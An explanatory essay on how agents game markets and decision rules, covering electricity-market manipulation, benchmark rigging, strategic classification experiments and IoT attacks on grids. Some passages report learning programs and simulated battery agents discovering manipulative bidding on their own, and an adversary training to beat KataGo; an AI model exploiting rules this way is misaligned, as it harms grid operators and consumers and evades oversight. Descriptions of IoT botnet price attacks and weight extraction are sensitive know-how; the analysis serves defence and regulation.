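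This happens because honesty is already the company's best choice if we ignore the contract. A small departure from honesty therefore loses the company very little, just as a short step from the top of a smooth hill loses hardly any height. The price, however, changes in proportion to the departure. *Robust Benchmark Design* (Duffie and Dworczak, 2014) cites a report of oil traders using this kind of leverage. They offered a small amount of oil at a loss to lower a published price, then bought whole shiploads at that price.

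The argument fails if the cost is steep from the start. If the company lost $120 on the first MWh it withheld, a $100 gain wouldn't cover the loss. Duffie and Dworczak's own model has costs like this, proportional to the distortion, so some traders stay honest. Manipulation becomes unavoidable in their model only when the gain from moving the benchmark is large relative to the cost of manipulation, the average size of a trade and the number of trades.

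A high cost doesn't guarantee honesty, though. The factory that inflated its demand-response baseline paid full price for the extra power it used. For each megawatt it added to the baseline, it spent $5,040 and got back $27,360.

The argument also assumes that the victim responds to small changes. A firm that hires everyone who scores above 60 does not react if a candidate's score moves from 40 to 41. But if the manipulator doesn't know the cutoff, each extra point adds a little to the chance of passing it, so the average effect can again be roughly proportional to the points gained.

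### Penalties, detection and uncertainty

The power company's calculation changes as follows when one thing at a time gets in its way:

| Obstacle | Best amount to withhold | Net profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 MWh | $10,000 |
| A fixed cost of $5,000 | 200 MWh | $5,000 |
| An expected penalty of $50 per MWh | 100 MWh | $2,500 |
| A one-in-four chance that withholding lowers the price by $0.10 per MWh instead of raising it | 100 MWh | $2,500 |
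| A market ten times as large | 20 MWh | $100 |

A *fixed cost*, such as a flat fine that the company is sure to pay, stops this company only if it exceeds $10,000. Below that, the company still withholds the full 200 MWh, because it pays the same however much it withholds. A fixed cost is therefore best at stopping manipulators with small stakes. With a contract for 500 MWh, the company could earn at most $2,500, so a cost of $5,000 would be enough to stop it.

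The effect of *detection risk* depends on how it grows with the amount withheld. Suppose each MWh withheld adds a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of a $50,000 penalty. The expected penalty is then $50 per MWh, which halves the amount withheld. Doubling the penalty would stop the manipulation. But investigators tend to overlook small deviations. If the expected penalty were 0.25*q*² dollars for *q* MWh withheld, it would be negligible for small amounts, and the company would still withhold 100 MWh and make $5,000.

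Small manipulations are hard to notice and hard to prosecute. *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets*, by the economist Anthony Lee Zhang (2018), describes the traditional test used by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets. The commission has to prove that the accused could influence prices, intended to create a price that did not reflect legitimate supply and demand, and did create one. It lost many of its early cases. Newer laws don't require proof that the price moved, but Zhang writes that most recent cases still rest on emails and phone calls that reveal the traders' intent.

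*Uncertainty* about the size of the effect does not deter a manipulator that cares only about its average profit. If each MWh withheld were equally likely to raise the price by $0.20 or not at all, the company would expect the same $10,000. Knowing the direction of the effect matters much more. If a rise and an equal fall were equally likely, withholding would have no expected benefit. Similarly, a manipulator that does not know a learner's payoffs can do very badly because it may be steering the learner the wrong way.

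### Being small in a large market

Economists usually assume that buyers and sellers take prices as given. Postlewaite and Roberts (1976), in *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies*, found that a consumer can generally gain by misstating their demand to influence prices, but that this gain shrinks to zero as the number of consumers grows.

In the power company's case, the profit shrinks with the square of the market's size. If the market is ten times as large and the contract stays the same, each MWh withheld moves the price by $0.01, and the best profit falls from $10,000 to $100. In a market 100 times as large, it is $1. Even if ten such companies pushed the price up in the market ten times as large, they would together withhold 200 MWh and raise the price by $2, compared with $20 in the original market.

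Postlewaite and Roberts's result holds if the market grows by adding identical copies of everyone in it, or if it approaches a limit where prices respond continuously to changes in the economy. The second case requires continuity because prices can jump. In the city with three power plants, the price is $60 while plant B has spare capacity and $200 once the city needs plant C. If demand is within 1 MW of that point, an owner can withhold 1 MW and raise the price by $140, however large the city is.

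Whether this manipulation is possible depends on the size of the market where the victim measures the price, which can be much smaller than the market where the manipulator profits. Zhang gives the example of a trader whose contract pays the price of 10 million units of natural gas at the Houston Ship Channel, a trading point in Texas. If buying 2 million units of real gas there raises the price from $3 to $5 a unit, the contract gains $20 million. Even if the trader paid $5 a unit for all the gas and resold it at $3, it would lose only $4 million.

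Trading there is thin compared with the contracts tied to the benchmark. By Zhang's figures, the benchmark was based on about 1.4 million units of trading a week, while the contracts exceeded 75 million units for many delivery months. In 2008 the CFTC fined Energy Transfer Partners $10 million for selling gas there in 2005 to push the benchmark down.

But a contract market can be much larger than the market behind its benchmark without being easy to manipulate. In Zhang's model, manipulation depends on a trader's *capacity share*, which is the trader's fraction of the extra buying that would occur across the whole market if the price fell by a dollar. A trader with a share of 10% and contracts for 1,000 units buys about 100 extra units to move the price. Zhang estimates that the largest trader's share ranges from about a tenth to a third across American futures markets. Chicago Booth's *The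 Two Big Strategic Mistakes That Investors Make* reports that Zhang's index of vulnerability gave little cause for concern about gold, cattle or Brent crude oil, but did give cause for concern about the Houston gas contract.

A famous benchmark can also be vulnerable. The VIX, an index of expected swings in the American stock market, depends partly on the prices of rarely traded options. Zhang's model predicts that manipulation adds about 22 times as much variance to the index as real changes in volatility do.

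Even a few informed traders can have a large influence, because others learn from what they do. *On Price-Taking Behavior in Asymmetric Information Economies* presents a model in which a few producers with private information can gain by misleading the market. Their influence shrinks as the number of informed producers grows.

Size also has no effect on manipulation that doesn't work by moving a price. *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2019) proposes testing whether a participant too small to affect any price would still gain by misreporting what it wants. If it would not, honesty is close to optimal once the market is large enough. A market that allows inc-dec gaming fails this test, because even a tiny plant can sell at one price and buy back at a lower one, and adding more plants does not close the gap between the two prices.

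### Can any rule be immune?

A large market may make manipulation unprofitable without making it impossible. A much older question, from the theory of voting, is whether a rule can make honesty the best choice in every situation. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that hardly any voting rule can do this.

Their theorem covers every rule that meets these conditions:

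- It picks a single winner from the voters' rankings, without using chance.
- At least three options can win.
- Voters may rank the options in any order.
- No voter is a dictator, whose favourite among those options always wins.

Under any such rule, a voter can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking. For example, suppose three people vote for A and three for B, and A wins ties. A seventh voter likes C best and A least. If they vote honestly for C, A wins the tie, so they do better by voting for B, who then wins.

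Each condition is necessary. With only two options, nobody can gain by voting against their own favourite under majority rule. Chance also helps: if the rule draws one ballot at random and adopts its first choice, everyone should put their true favourite first. (Few people would want to choose a government this way.)

The other important exception applies when voters' preferences are restricted. Suppose five people choose a room temperature and each prefers temperatures closer to their own ideal. Their ideals are 18, 19, 21, 23 and 24 degrees. If the rule takes the average, the result is 21, and the person who wants 23 can get exactly that by asking for 33. The median is also 21, but asking for 33 doesn't change it. This person can move the median only by asking for less than 21, which makes the result worse for them.

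We should be careful about applying the theorem to markets, because *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* defines manipulation as misreporting one's preferences, which is closer to input spoofing than to closing a power plant. But Gibbard proved a more general result that covers any procedure whose outcome depends on what people do. Unless the procedure is trivial, it can't guarantee everyone a strategy that is best whatever the others do.

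But even this result assumes that participants could have any preferences, while a power company mostly wants money. When preferences are more limited, lying may offer no advantage. In a single-item auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, for example, a bidder who cares only about the item and the price can never do better than bidding what the item is worth to it. The theorem also proves only that someone could gain by lying in some situation, not how often such situations arise or how large the gain would be.

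### When can a trader profit from moving a price?

The power company needed a contract to profit from the higher price, but a trader may be able to profit from the market alone by buying, pushing the price up and selling. Huberman and Stanzl (2004), in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, worked out when such a *round trip* is profitable. They separate the temporary effect of a trade, which changes only the price of that trade, from its permanent effect on later prices.

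If the permanent effect follows the same rule at all times, it has to be proportional to the size of the trade. Otherwise a trader who can trade often enough can make unlimited expected profits that grow faster than the risk. The temporary effect can follow a wider range of rules.

Suppose each share bought raises the price by 2 cents and each share sold lowers it by 1 cent. A trader buys ten shares one at a time, paying 2, 4 and so on up to 20 cents above the starting price, which adds up to 110 cents. The trader then sells them one at a time at 19, 18 and so on down to 10 cents above the starting price, which adds up to 145 cents, and makes a profit of 35 cents. If buying and selling both moved the price by 1 cent per share, the same trader would lose 10 cents.

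A proportional effect can still be exploited if its strength changes over time. In Huberman and Stanzl's example, the price starts at $10. Each unit bought in either of the first two periods raises it by $1, while sales in the third period don't move it. A trader who buys 5 units at $15 and 5 more at $20 spends $175, then sells all ten for $200. Manipulation is possible if the market's ability to absorb trades improves enough while the trader waits to sell.

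Real markets do not obviously meet these conditions. Huberman and Stanzl cite some studies in which large purchases moved prices more than large sales, and others in which sales moved them more. Taken literally, either finding would mean that traders can profit from round trips. The other explanation is that the studies treated the effect of a trade as constant when it varies over time. In later models, the effect can fade. Gatheral (2009), in *Price manipulation in models of the order book*, explains that to prevent manipulation, an effect that fades exponentially still has to be proportional to trade size, while one that fades according to a power law can take other forms within limits.

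These results do not rule out two kinds of manipulation. Huberman and Stanzl treat everyone else's orders as random, so their analysis does not cover momentum ignition, where the manipulator knows that other programs will follow. They also leave out contracts tied to the price. Even if no one can profit from manipulation by trading in the market alone, a trader who holds such a contract elsewhere can profit if it pays more than the round trip loses.

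### Does secrecy help?

The manipulator must be able to predict the decision rule, so hiding the rule can make manipulation harder. CDEP's *Manipulation-Proof Prediction*, a project summary from a research centre at Columbia University, notes that disclosing a rule makes gaming worse. But the manipulator can still observe the decisions a secret rule produces, and JP Morgan learned a lot from its daily results.

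Some rules are very easy to learn by submitting trial inputs. Suppose a lender computes a score as a constant plus a weighted sum of 20 figures, keeps the weights secret and tells each applicant their score. Someone who submits 21 trial applications, changing one figure at a time, can recover the constant and all 20 weights exactly. If the lender reveals only whether it accepts the application, the manipulator needs more trials. Manheim cites similar techniques that "steal" more complicated machine-learning models.

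A rough estimate may be enough for the manipulator. If the power company thought that each MWh withheld moved the price by $0.05, half the true figure, it would withhold 100 MWh and still make $7,500, three quarters of the maximum. Overestimating is more dangerous, because a company that believed the figure was $0.20 would withhold 400 MWh and make nothing. A cautious manipulator therefore starts small.

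Secrecy is more useful when trials are expensive, when the victim decides only once, or when the rule changes faster than anyone can learn it. But it may be less useful than it seems. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) tested decision rules with a custom app in Nairobi, Kenya. According to CDEP, rules designed with manipulation in mind outperformed standard ones, and publishing them reduced their performance only slightly. This is one setting, and a manipulator with millions of dollars at stake would probably try harder than the app's users did.

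### Are simple victims easier to exploit?

Manheim thinks exploitable objectives become more likely as the victim and its objective get simpler, and as the system that the parties act on gets more complex. He expects agents with more accurate models of their opponents to manipulate simple agents. Yet he also writes that many of these failures are worse for more sophisticated agents, and that more sophisticated models are more likely to trigger them.

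Manheim suggests this is a likely pattern but hasn't measured it, and the evidence from the cases is mixed. Simple rules are easier to predict. Anyone can work out when a program that compares two moving averages will buy, and Eisen took about a week to find the pricing rules behind the $23 million book. But a simple rule may also leave a manipulator very little to influence. A shop that always charges $60 is perfectly predictable, but a rival can't change that price by changing its own.

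Complexity adds inputs and special cases, each of which an adversary may be able to exploit. California's grid operator had separate rules for start-up costs, minimum output, changes in output and reserves, and JP Morgan found ways to profit from most of them.

Complexity also protects a system less than one might expect. KataGo's network is far too complicated for a person to predict by reading it, but an adversary learned to beat it by training against a copy.

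## What protects a system against it?

Manipulation fails if any one of the five conditions is missing, so a defence only has to remove one. But most defences only weaken a condition, and they usually burden honest participants too.

### Using the same constraints in every market

Nodal pricing accounts for the same power lines in the day-ahead and real-time markets, which removes the omission that inc-dec gaming exploits. The gas plant that sold at $50 and bought back at $20 would then face a price of about $20 in both markets and earn nothing from the trade.

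This change has made the game less of a problem in the United States. However, Holmberg points out that American day-ahead markets normally ignore voltage limits, so companies might still game those. JP Morgan also exploited California's top-ups after the state had adopted nodal pricing, so correcting one omission doesn't correct the others.

Europe has resisted local prices mainly for political reasons. Splitting a country into more zones also tends to reduce trade in long-term contracts and make investment riskier. Italy redrew its zones in 2021, and by Holmberg's figures its spending on redispatch and similar corrections fell from €1.47 billion in 2020 to €63 million in 2022. It is unclear how much the new zones contributed to this fall, because Italy also installed new grid equipment and improved its forecasts, and the COVID lockdown had inflated the 2020 figure.

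A country that keeps a single price can get some of the same effect from local network charges. Suppose plants in the windy region paid $30 for each megawatt-hour they produced. A plant with running costs of $20 would then save $50 by shutting down, so it would pay up to $50 to buy back power it had already sold. The buy-back price would rise to the day-ahead price, and the gas plant would gain nothing. But the operator has to set the charge in advance, so it also discourages useful production on days when the line has room.

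### Fixing and capping bids

A fixed bid stops a company from changing an input once it knows what the operator needs. In 2012 CAISO notified JP Morgan that it was about to order one of the bank's plants to run. The bank then raised that plant's price from below $50 to $1,000 per megawatt-hour, according to FERC. Holmberg recommends that bids in the real-time market stay the same all day, with exceptions for short-term storage and for consumers who reduce demand. This rule would have blocked the 2012 price increase, but not the midnight scheme, in which the bank changed its prices between one day and the next. It would also stop honest owners from adjusting their bids when their costs change during the day.

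A price cap reduces the gain from gaming. Suppose a plant can sell at $50 day-ahead, or hold back and collect $200 in redispatch. Capping the redispatch price at $80 cuts the reward for holding back from $150 to $30. Van der Holst and colleagues point out that caps and long-term contracts narrow the gap between the markets but leave some incentive to game. A cap of $50 would remove the incentive here, but it would also drive away any plant that costs more than $50 to run, and the operator may need that plant.

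### Limiting a company's connection in advance

Van der Holst and colleagues simulated a defence that limits how far a company can inflate its plans. They modelled it on a Dutch contract that guarantees a customer its full grid connection for only 85% of the hours in a year. In the other hours, the operator can reduce the connection if it does so before the day-ahead market closes.

In the simulation, one company charges 15,000 electric cars at two points on a local network. It can schedule extra charging at busy times and then collect €100 per megawatt-hour for cancelling it. The operator can cut the company's connection from 12 MW to 2 MW at one point and from 6 MW to 2 MW at the other. The table shows how much these cuts reduced the operator's redispatch costs on one simulated day in June 2023.

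| Hours a day the operator can limit each connection | Operator does not expect gaming | Operator expects gaming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2% | 17.5% |
| 3 | 24.4% | 31.0% |
| 5 | 27.5% | 43.1% |

The paper's headline saving of about 25% comes from an operator that does not expect gaming. That operator used its limits between 2 and 4 p.m., when cheap power would have caused congestion anyway, but the gaming happened mostly between 5 and 7 p.m. Much of the 25% is therefore ordinary congestion relief. The difference between the two columns better shows how much the operator gains by planning for manipulation.

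The limits cost the company almost nothing, partly because gaming happened to be unprofitable that day. Gaming had raised the company's average costs by 16.4%, because day-ahead power cost nearly as much as the €100 the company received for cancelling. On a day when gaming was profitable, the company would have had more to lose from the limits. The model also assumes that the operator and the company know each other's objectives and that the company knows exactly how its customers will charge their cars. Van der Holst and colleagues therefore treat the results as upper bounds.

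### Making honesty the best bid

In a *second-price auction*, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an item is worth $100 to a bidder. If the best rival bid is $80, any bid above $80 wins and pays $80. Bidding $85 instead of $100 saves nothing, and bidding $75 loses the auction and the $20 gain. If the best rival bid is $110, the bidder can win only by paying $110 for something worth $100. A bid affects whether the bidder wins but not the price it pays if it does, so the bidder can't gain by misstating the item's value.

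The protection covers only bidders who act alone. Rivals can agree to stay out, and a dishonest seller can plant a fake bid of $99.

Economists have extended the idea to markets with many buyers and sellers. The operator pays each company the amount by which its presence reduces everyone else's costs. In the city that needs 500 MW, the line and the rival's plant can supply only 400 MW, so without the company there would be a blackout. If each missing megawatt-hour costs the city $5,000, the company's presence saves the others $520,000 an hour, so the operator has to pay it that much. Closing plant B would lower the payment by $10,000 and save the company only $3,000 in running costs, so the company keeps B open.

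The city pays a lot to make the company honest. Under ordinary pricing, the city paid $30,000 for all its electricity with plant B open and $100,000 with B closed. The new rule removes the gain from closing the plant but pays the company for the full value of its market power.

### Prediction rules that expect gaming

A lender can estimate how far borrowers will alter their data and allow for it, even though it can't easily make honesty the best choice for every borrower. Computer scientists call this problem *strategic classification*. The decision-maker publishes a rule for sorting people, each person changes their data if the better outcome is worth the trouble, and the decision-maker chooses the rule anticipating these changes. People can still predict the rule and change its inputs, but the rule now takes that manipulation into account. Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016 that finding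 a nearly optimal rule is computationally hard in general, but they also gave an efficient method for some assumptions about what it takes to change the data, as Björkegren and colleagues recount.

Hennessy and Goodhart studied how manipulation affects *penalised regressions*. An ordinary regression chooses the weights that best fit past data. A penalised regression also adds a penalty for large weights, to avoid fitting noise. The *ridge* penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, and the *lasso* penalty to the sum of their absolute values.

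Suppose that changing an input by *m* costs a person *cm*²/2 dollars, and that each extra point on the prediction is worth a dollar. If the rule gives the input a weight of β, the person gains β*m* dollars before costs and does best to choose *m* = β/*c*. This raises the prediction by β*m* = β²/*c*. Over several inputs with the same cost, the total error is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, like the ridge penalty. If people can instead shift each input up to a fixed limit at almost no cost, but cannot shift it further, the error is proportional to the lasso penalty.

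The right correction depends on how people manipulate. If everyone adds the same amount to an input, the decision-maker can lower the constant, as the lender in the credit-scoring example did. If everyone inflates an input by 10%, the decision-maker can divide its weight by 1.1. Both corrections require knowing how much effort or money manipulation takes, and they are exact only if everyone manipulates to the same extent.

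### The experiment in Kenya

People differ in practice, and someone has to measure the costs. Björkegren and colleagues did this with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, whose phones ran an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their behaviour. The app imitated digital lenders, which use such data to decide who gets a loan. Each week it offered participants one of three kinds of challenge:

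1. In control weeks, participants received a flat payment, so the app recorded their natural behaviour.
2. In simple challenges, the app paid for one behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each evening text. The researchers varied the amounts at random to measure how easily people could change each behaviour.
3. In complex challenges, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, roughly $10, if the app guessed that they had some characteristic, such as a high income. Some faced a standard lasso rule and others a rule that allowed for manipulation. Some also saw the formula, with sliders for working out what they would earn.

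People could very easily manipulate how many texts they sent. Björkegren and colleagues estimate in their online appendix that the same small reward per action would produce about 14 times as many extra outgoing texts as extra outgoing calls. Unlike a standard rule, the robust rule accounts for this difference by moving weight away from behaviours that people can easily change.

Showing participants the formula reduced the performance of the standard rules by 23%, but that of the robust rules by only 9.3%. The robust rules therefore reduced the loss from disclosure by 59%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 22% to 96%. The estimates differ between versions of the paper, but in every version the robust rules lost less than half as much performance as the standard ones. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports losses of 23% for the standard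 rules and about 8% for the robust rules, and *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023) reports 17% and 6%.

The robust rule is less accurate if nobody manipulates it, but the price can be tiny. For income, the appendix predicts the following typical errors in the weekly payment:

| Rule for guessing income | Formula secret | Formula disclosed |
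|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.57 | $3.88 |
| Robust, with costs from the experiment | $3.58 | $3.59 |
| Robust, with costs from a survey | $3.58 | $3.64 |

The last row is encouraging because asking people hypothetical questions is much cheaper than paying them for weeks. But these errors are predictions from the researchers' own model. For guessing intelligence, the model predicted almost no difference between the rules.

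The method suits a lender with thousands of small borrowers better than a grid operator facing one bank, JP Morgan. The operator can't run randomised challenges on the bank, and the bank's costs might be very different from anyone else's.

### Why retraining may not be enough

Many companies wait for people to game a rule and then retrain it on the new data, hoping to correct it before manipulators gain much. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case in which this fails badly. The standard rule had an average squared error of 0.25 on its training data and 4,198 once people responded to it. Retraining reduced the error in use to 1,491, but a second round raised it to 4,215 and a third lowered it to 1,488.

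The rule kept switching between two sets of weights. When people manipulated one behaviour, retraining moved the weight to others. People then stopped manipulating the first behaviour, which made it look reliable again. A rule designed from the start to account for manipulation had an error of 6.9. The researchers picked the numbers to show how much damage manipulation can do. In other cases, retraining settles.

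A designer can be tempted to abandon a rule that reduces gaming because the rule works. In *Improving Information*, Frankel and Kartik study a designer who commits to giving manipulable data less weight. People then manipulate the data less, which makes the data more informative. The designer's best response is then to give the data more weight, but doing so brings the gaming back.

### Randomness and secrecy

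Keeping a rule secret makes it harder to predict, but people can still learn about it from its decisions. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg story about a fraudster who spent several months working out a digital lender's rule with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in one day. Randomising a rule can keep the next decision uncertain even for someone who knows the whole procedure.

Suppose a grid operator pays consumers to reduce demand, and each consumer states its own baseline. If the operator does not call on a consumer to cut its use, the consumer has to use the amount it stated. Adding an unneeded megawatt-hour to the baseline earns $100 if the operator calls and wastes $30 of power if it doesn't. Inflating the baseline is therefore profitable only if the chance of a call is above 30/130, or about 23%. An operator can keep each consumer's chance below that by picking consumers at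 random from a large pool.

Van der Holst and colleagues summarise two studies of random selection, by Vuelvas and colleagues and by Muthirayan and colleagues. Both found that a small enough degree of randomness could reduce gaming without a significant loss of efficiency. Some loss is hard to avoid, because the operator sometimes passes over the cheapest offer. If it takes a $60 offer instead of a $50 one a tenth of the time, it pays 2% more on average. The findings also assume many participants, because in a local network with only one seller the operator has nobody else to pick.

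Unpredictability can also arise by accident. Holmberg cites an argument by Bjørndalen that gaming is harder on local networks, partly because neighbouring operators can have completely different practices. A trader would have to study each operator separately. These differences may protect less well against learning programs, since the simulated battery agents learned to game a local network from their own results and public information.

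### What better learning leaves open

A learning algorithm with low swap regret stops a manipulator from earning more than its Stackelberg value in the long run, but this protection can take millions of rounds to take effect.

The guarantee also does not change the Stackelberg value. When the power company closes plant B, the grid software already responds as well as it can by calling on plant C. The company still profits, and a better learning algorithm would not prevent that.

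### Does it help to optimise less?

Some researchers propose that AI systems settle for a good option instead of searching for the best. A *quantilizer*, for example, picks at random from the highest-scoring fraction of its options. Manheim argues that such limits can keep a system from exploiting others but do not effectively defend a victim.

The first half of this argument holds if manipulative options are rare. Suppose a power company's planning program compares 1,000 maintenance schedules, and the five most profitable ones work by driving up the price of electricity. A program that maximises profit will always choose one of those five, while a program that picks at random from the best 100 will choose one of them only 5% of the time. But the company earns less with the second program, so it has little reason to install it unless someone forces it to.

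How well a victim can protect itself depends on how many options the manipulator controls. In the goal-poisoning example, five options were truly worth 1, and five were worth −1 but had very noisy scores. A victim that took the highest-scoring option averaged −0.53. If it instead picks at random from the top five, a bad option gets into that group only when noise lifts its score above 1, which happens about 25% of the time. The victim then averages about +0.50, so Manheim is too pessimistic about this case.

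Choosing at random among the top options protects a victim from a few freak scores, but not from a stronger manipulator that can shape most of the options that look good. If the manipulator can make all five bad options score 2, they fill the top five, and the victim gets −1 every time. The hiring firm also gains nothing from picking at random among the candidates who reach its cutoff, because their average loyalty to the agency is still 0.74. Lowering the cutoff from 2 to 0 would reduce the agency's gain to 0.40, but the average ability of the firm's hires would fall from 1.32 to 0.56.

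### Monitoring and the law

Monitoring gives the victim a chance to correct itself, as when a human operator overrode the software in Michigan. It works less well against a careful manipulator. Van der Holst and colleagues note that checks on self-reported baselines are less effective when companies submit figures that look reasonable for their equipment.

Penalties reduce the expected gain. In the United States, FERC's anti-manipulation rule has three elements:

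- The company used a fraudulent scheme, made a material false statement or omission, or acted in a way that works as a fraud.
- It did so with *scienter*, the legal term for a guilty state of mind.
- The conduct had a connection with a sale or purchase of electricity that FERC regulates.

The rule is broad because of Enron. Enron and others had argued that a regulator should list specific misconduct in advance. FERC replied in 2004 that this would let it pursue only "last year's misconduct". Congress gave FERC wider powers in 2005, and FERC modelled its rule on a Securities and Exchange Commission rule against securities fraud. Under both rules, conduct can be deceptive even if nobody makes a false statement, which matters for adversarial Goodhart because everything the manipulator reports can be true.

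But a broad rule has to separate manipulation from ordinary business, and it does so largely by intent. In the JP Morgan case, FERC's staff inferred intent from the bank's test bids, its expected losses at market prices, and its knowledge that the grid operators got nothing in return for the inflated payments.

A learning program could find the same strategy without anyone at the company planning it. The simulated aggregator held back power because its reward covered all three stages of trading. The company would have no emails about congesting the grid, but it would have records of trial bids and of losses in one market followed by larger gains in another. A regulator could also rerun the program in a simulator with the suspect payment removed. If the loss-making bids disappeared, that would show that the strategy's purpose was to collect the payment, but not whether anyone at the company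 knew about it.

FERC's Order No. 670, which introduced the rule, covers recklessness as well as deliberate intent. A company that saw such a pattern and let the program continue would therefore have a weak defence. The case against a company that never checked would be harder to prove, because FERC would have to show that failing to check was itself reckless.

Deliberate planning may not be enough for a conviction either. The brothers who baited cryptocurrency bots had planned their trades, but Judge Clarke acquitted them because the government had not proved a material misrepresentation.

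Narrower rules can avoid the question of intent. Terra-Gen's 2026 settlement, for example, rests on admitted breaches of such rules and leaves the question of manipulation open. In Britain, generators have had a special licence condition since 2012. Holmberg reports that in 2023 Ofgem fined the owner of a large gas plant £24 million for allegedly acting strategically when the operator needed the plant to produce less. The drawback, which FERC identified after Enron, is that specific rules cover only the tricks that someone has already thought of.

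Holmberg proposes that the operator normally pay market prices for redispatch, but switch to a regulated payment for any plant with too much market power or too large an opportunity to game in a given hour. The operator wouldn't have to judge the motive behind a bid, and the rule would apply whether a trader or a program had chosen it. The operator would need to recognise those hours in time and estimate what each plant costs to run, and an honest plant would lose money whenever the estimate was too low.

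## Could this cause harm on a large scale?

Manheim argues that some vulnerability to exploitation is unavoidable, and that it will get worse. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every model simplifies the system it represents. Even in Go, the number of ways a game can unfold dwarfs the number of atoms in the universe, so no player can consider them all.
2. Anyone who controls a system with a model simpler than the system itself will control it imperfectly.
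3. Other optimisers make a system far more complex. Two-player Texas Hold'em, a form of poker, has about 2.8 trillion possible deals without betting. Even limited betting raises the number of possibilities to about 10¹⁸, and the players also have to work out what each bet reveals and whether it is a bluff.
4. Complex systems in which several optimisers interact will therefore always contain errors that one can exploit in another.
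5. The failures will grow as such systems become more capable, faster and more common.

Manheim argues for the claims about simplification and complexity, but infers too quickly that errors can be exploited. A manipulator can use an error only if it can predict the error, influence it and gain from it. A player can also be safe without any model of its opponent. For example, someone who picks rock, paper or scissors at random breaks even on average against everyone. Manheim mentions that one simple version of two-player poker is "essentially weakly solved", which means that a known strategy loses almost nothing on average to any opponent.

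These safe strategies exist because the two players' interests are exactly opposed. Electricity and stock markets have many participants with partly shared interests, and no comparable guarantee covers them. Manheim's conclusion is therefore a reasonable expectation for large markets, but he has not proved it for every system.

Manheim offers little support for the claim that the failures will grow. Manheim cites the researcher Anders Sandberg, who points out that older and slower systems are easier to victimise. But this only shows that a gap in ability helps the manipulator, and the gap need not widen if victims improve too. Manheim also calls the failures so far "minimally disruptive" and accepts that a single dominant AI is a more important source of existential risk.

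Most of the manipulation described so far cost one market some money. The harm could be much larger if a manipulator exploited many systems that use the same rule or a system that runs critical infrastructure, or set off a chain reaction in which one system's response affects others.

### Many victims with the same rule

When many systems follow the same rule, a manipulator has to work it out only once. *Fair and Efficient Distributed EV Charging Coordination Using Threshold Cryptography* (2026) models electric cars that charge when power is cheapest. An attacker who falsifies the prices sent to the cars can make the most expensive hours look cheapest, so the cars charge during those hours first. The attacker can also choose expensive hours when the grid has spare capacity, so that peak demand doesn't change and nobody notices.

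Each victim can lose only a limited amount. If a car needs 30 kilowatt-hours a night and electricity prices range from $0.10 to $0.40 per kilowatt-hour, an attacker who sends it false prices can cost its owner at most $9. The owners of a million such cars could lose up to $9 million a night. This example is input spoofing, because the prices are false, but losses add up in the same way when an attacker exploits any rule that many systems share.

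The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warns that if many financial firms rely on a few AI models or data sets, they could take similar positions and make similar mistakes. A trader who found a signal that one popular model misreads could then influence the trades of every firm that uses that model.

### Hijacked ovens and air conditioners

The most closely studied attack on critical infrastructure uses household appliances. In *IoT Skimmer*, Shekari and Beyah consider an attacker who controls thousands of high-wattage internet-connected devices, such as air conditioners, ovens and car chargers. The attacker changes demand by switching them on or off, and the grid software adjusts the real-time price in response.

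They estimate that 50,000 devices would be enough, for about $4,000 a month. At 3 kilowatts each, the devices would draw 150 MW. In the city with three power plants, this would raise demand from 500 to 650 MW and the price from $60 to $200. The owner of plants A and B would make $45,000 an hour instead of $3,000, without closing a plant.

The attack combines intrusion with adversarial Goodhart. The attacker has to break into the devices, but the demand they create is real and the grid software works as designed.

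Shekari and Beyah used data from the New York and California electricity markets from May 2018 to May 2019. They estimated that the owner of 2,000 MW of power plants could make an extra $24 million a year. They also estimated that a hostile state that wanted only to cause losses could do $350 million of economic damage. They put the 2018 electricity market at $167 billion, so the damage would be about 0.2% of it.

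To avoid detection, the attacker would strike on about 100 days a year and keep the changes within the normal error of demand forecasts. On that schedule, $24 million a year works out to $240,000 per day of attack, far less than the "millions of dollars/day" on one of the researchers' slides. The researchers estimate that countermeasures could cut the gain by 80%. These include monitoring some of the devices, delaying the release of market data and limiting how sharply real-time prices respond to demand.

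Nobody knows whether anyone has tried this. Such devices lack the monitoring that would reveal a hijacking, according to Georgia Tech's *Baking and Boiling Botnets Could Drive Energy Market Swings and Damage* (2020).

The same devices might also cause blackouts. In 2018, Soltan and colleagues presented simulations in which sudden changes in demand caused local outages and, in the worst cases, large-scale blackouts. Later research found that the grid's existing protections would prevent large-scale harm. In *MaDIoT 2.0*, Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah challenge that finding by considering an attacker who knows the state of the grid and strikes when and where it is least stable.

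Other simulations are less alarming. In *A Cyber Insurance Policy for Hedging Against Load-Altering Attacks* (2025), attackers raise demand on one branch of a local network by 30% at 8 p.m. Costs go up, but the overall effect is "marginal" because the network can reduce other consumption and trade power.

### The 2010 flash crash

The best-known chain reaction among trading programs happened on 6 May 2010, when the main American share indices fell 5–6% in four and a half minutes. They recovered most of the loss within about 15 minutes.

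Staff at the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traced the crash to a mutual fund company that wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index). The company used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

The program's goal was to sell without overwhelming buyers, and its metric for how much they could absorb was trading volume. During the crash, high-frequency traders began rapidly passing the same contracts back and forth. If this raises volume from 10,000 to 40,000 contracts a minute, the program's sales rise from 900 to 3,600, even though no new buyers have arrived. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the official report concluded that high volume is not a reliable sign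 that a market can absorb sales.

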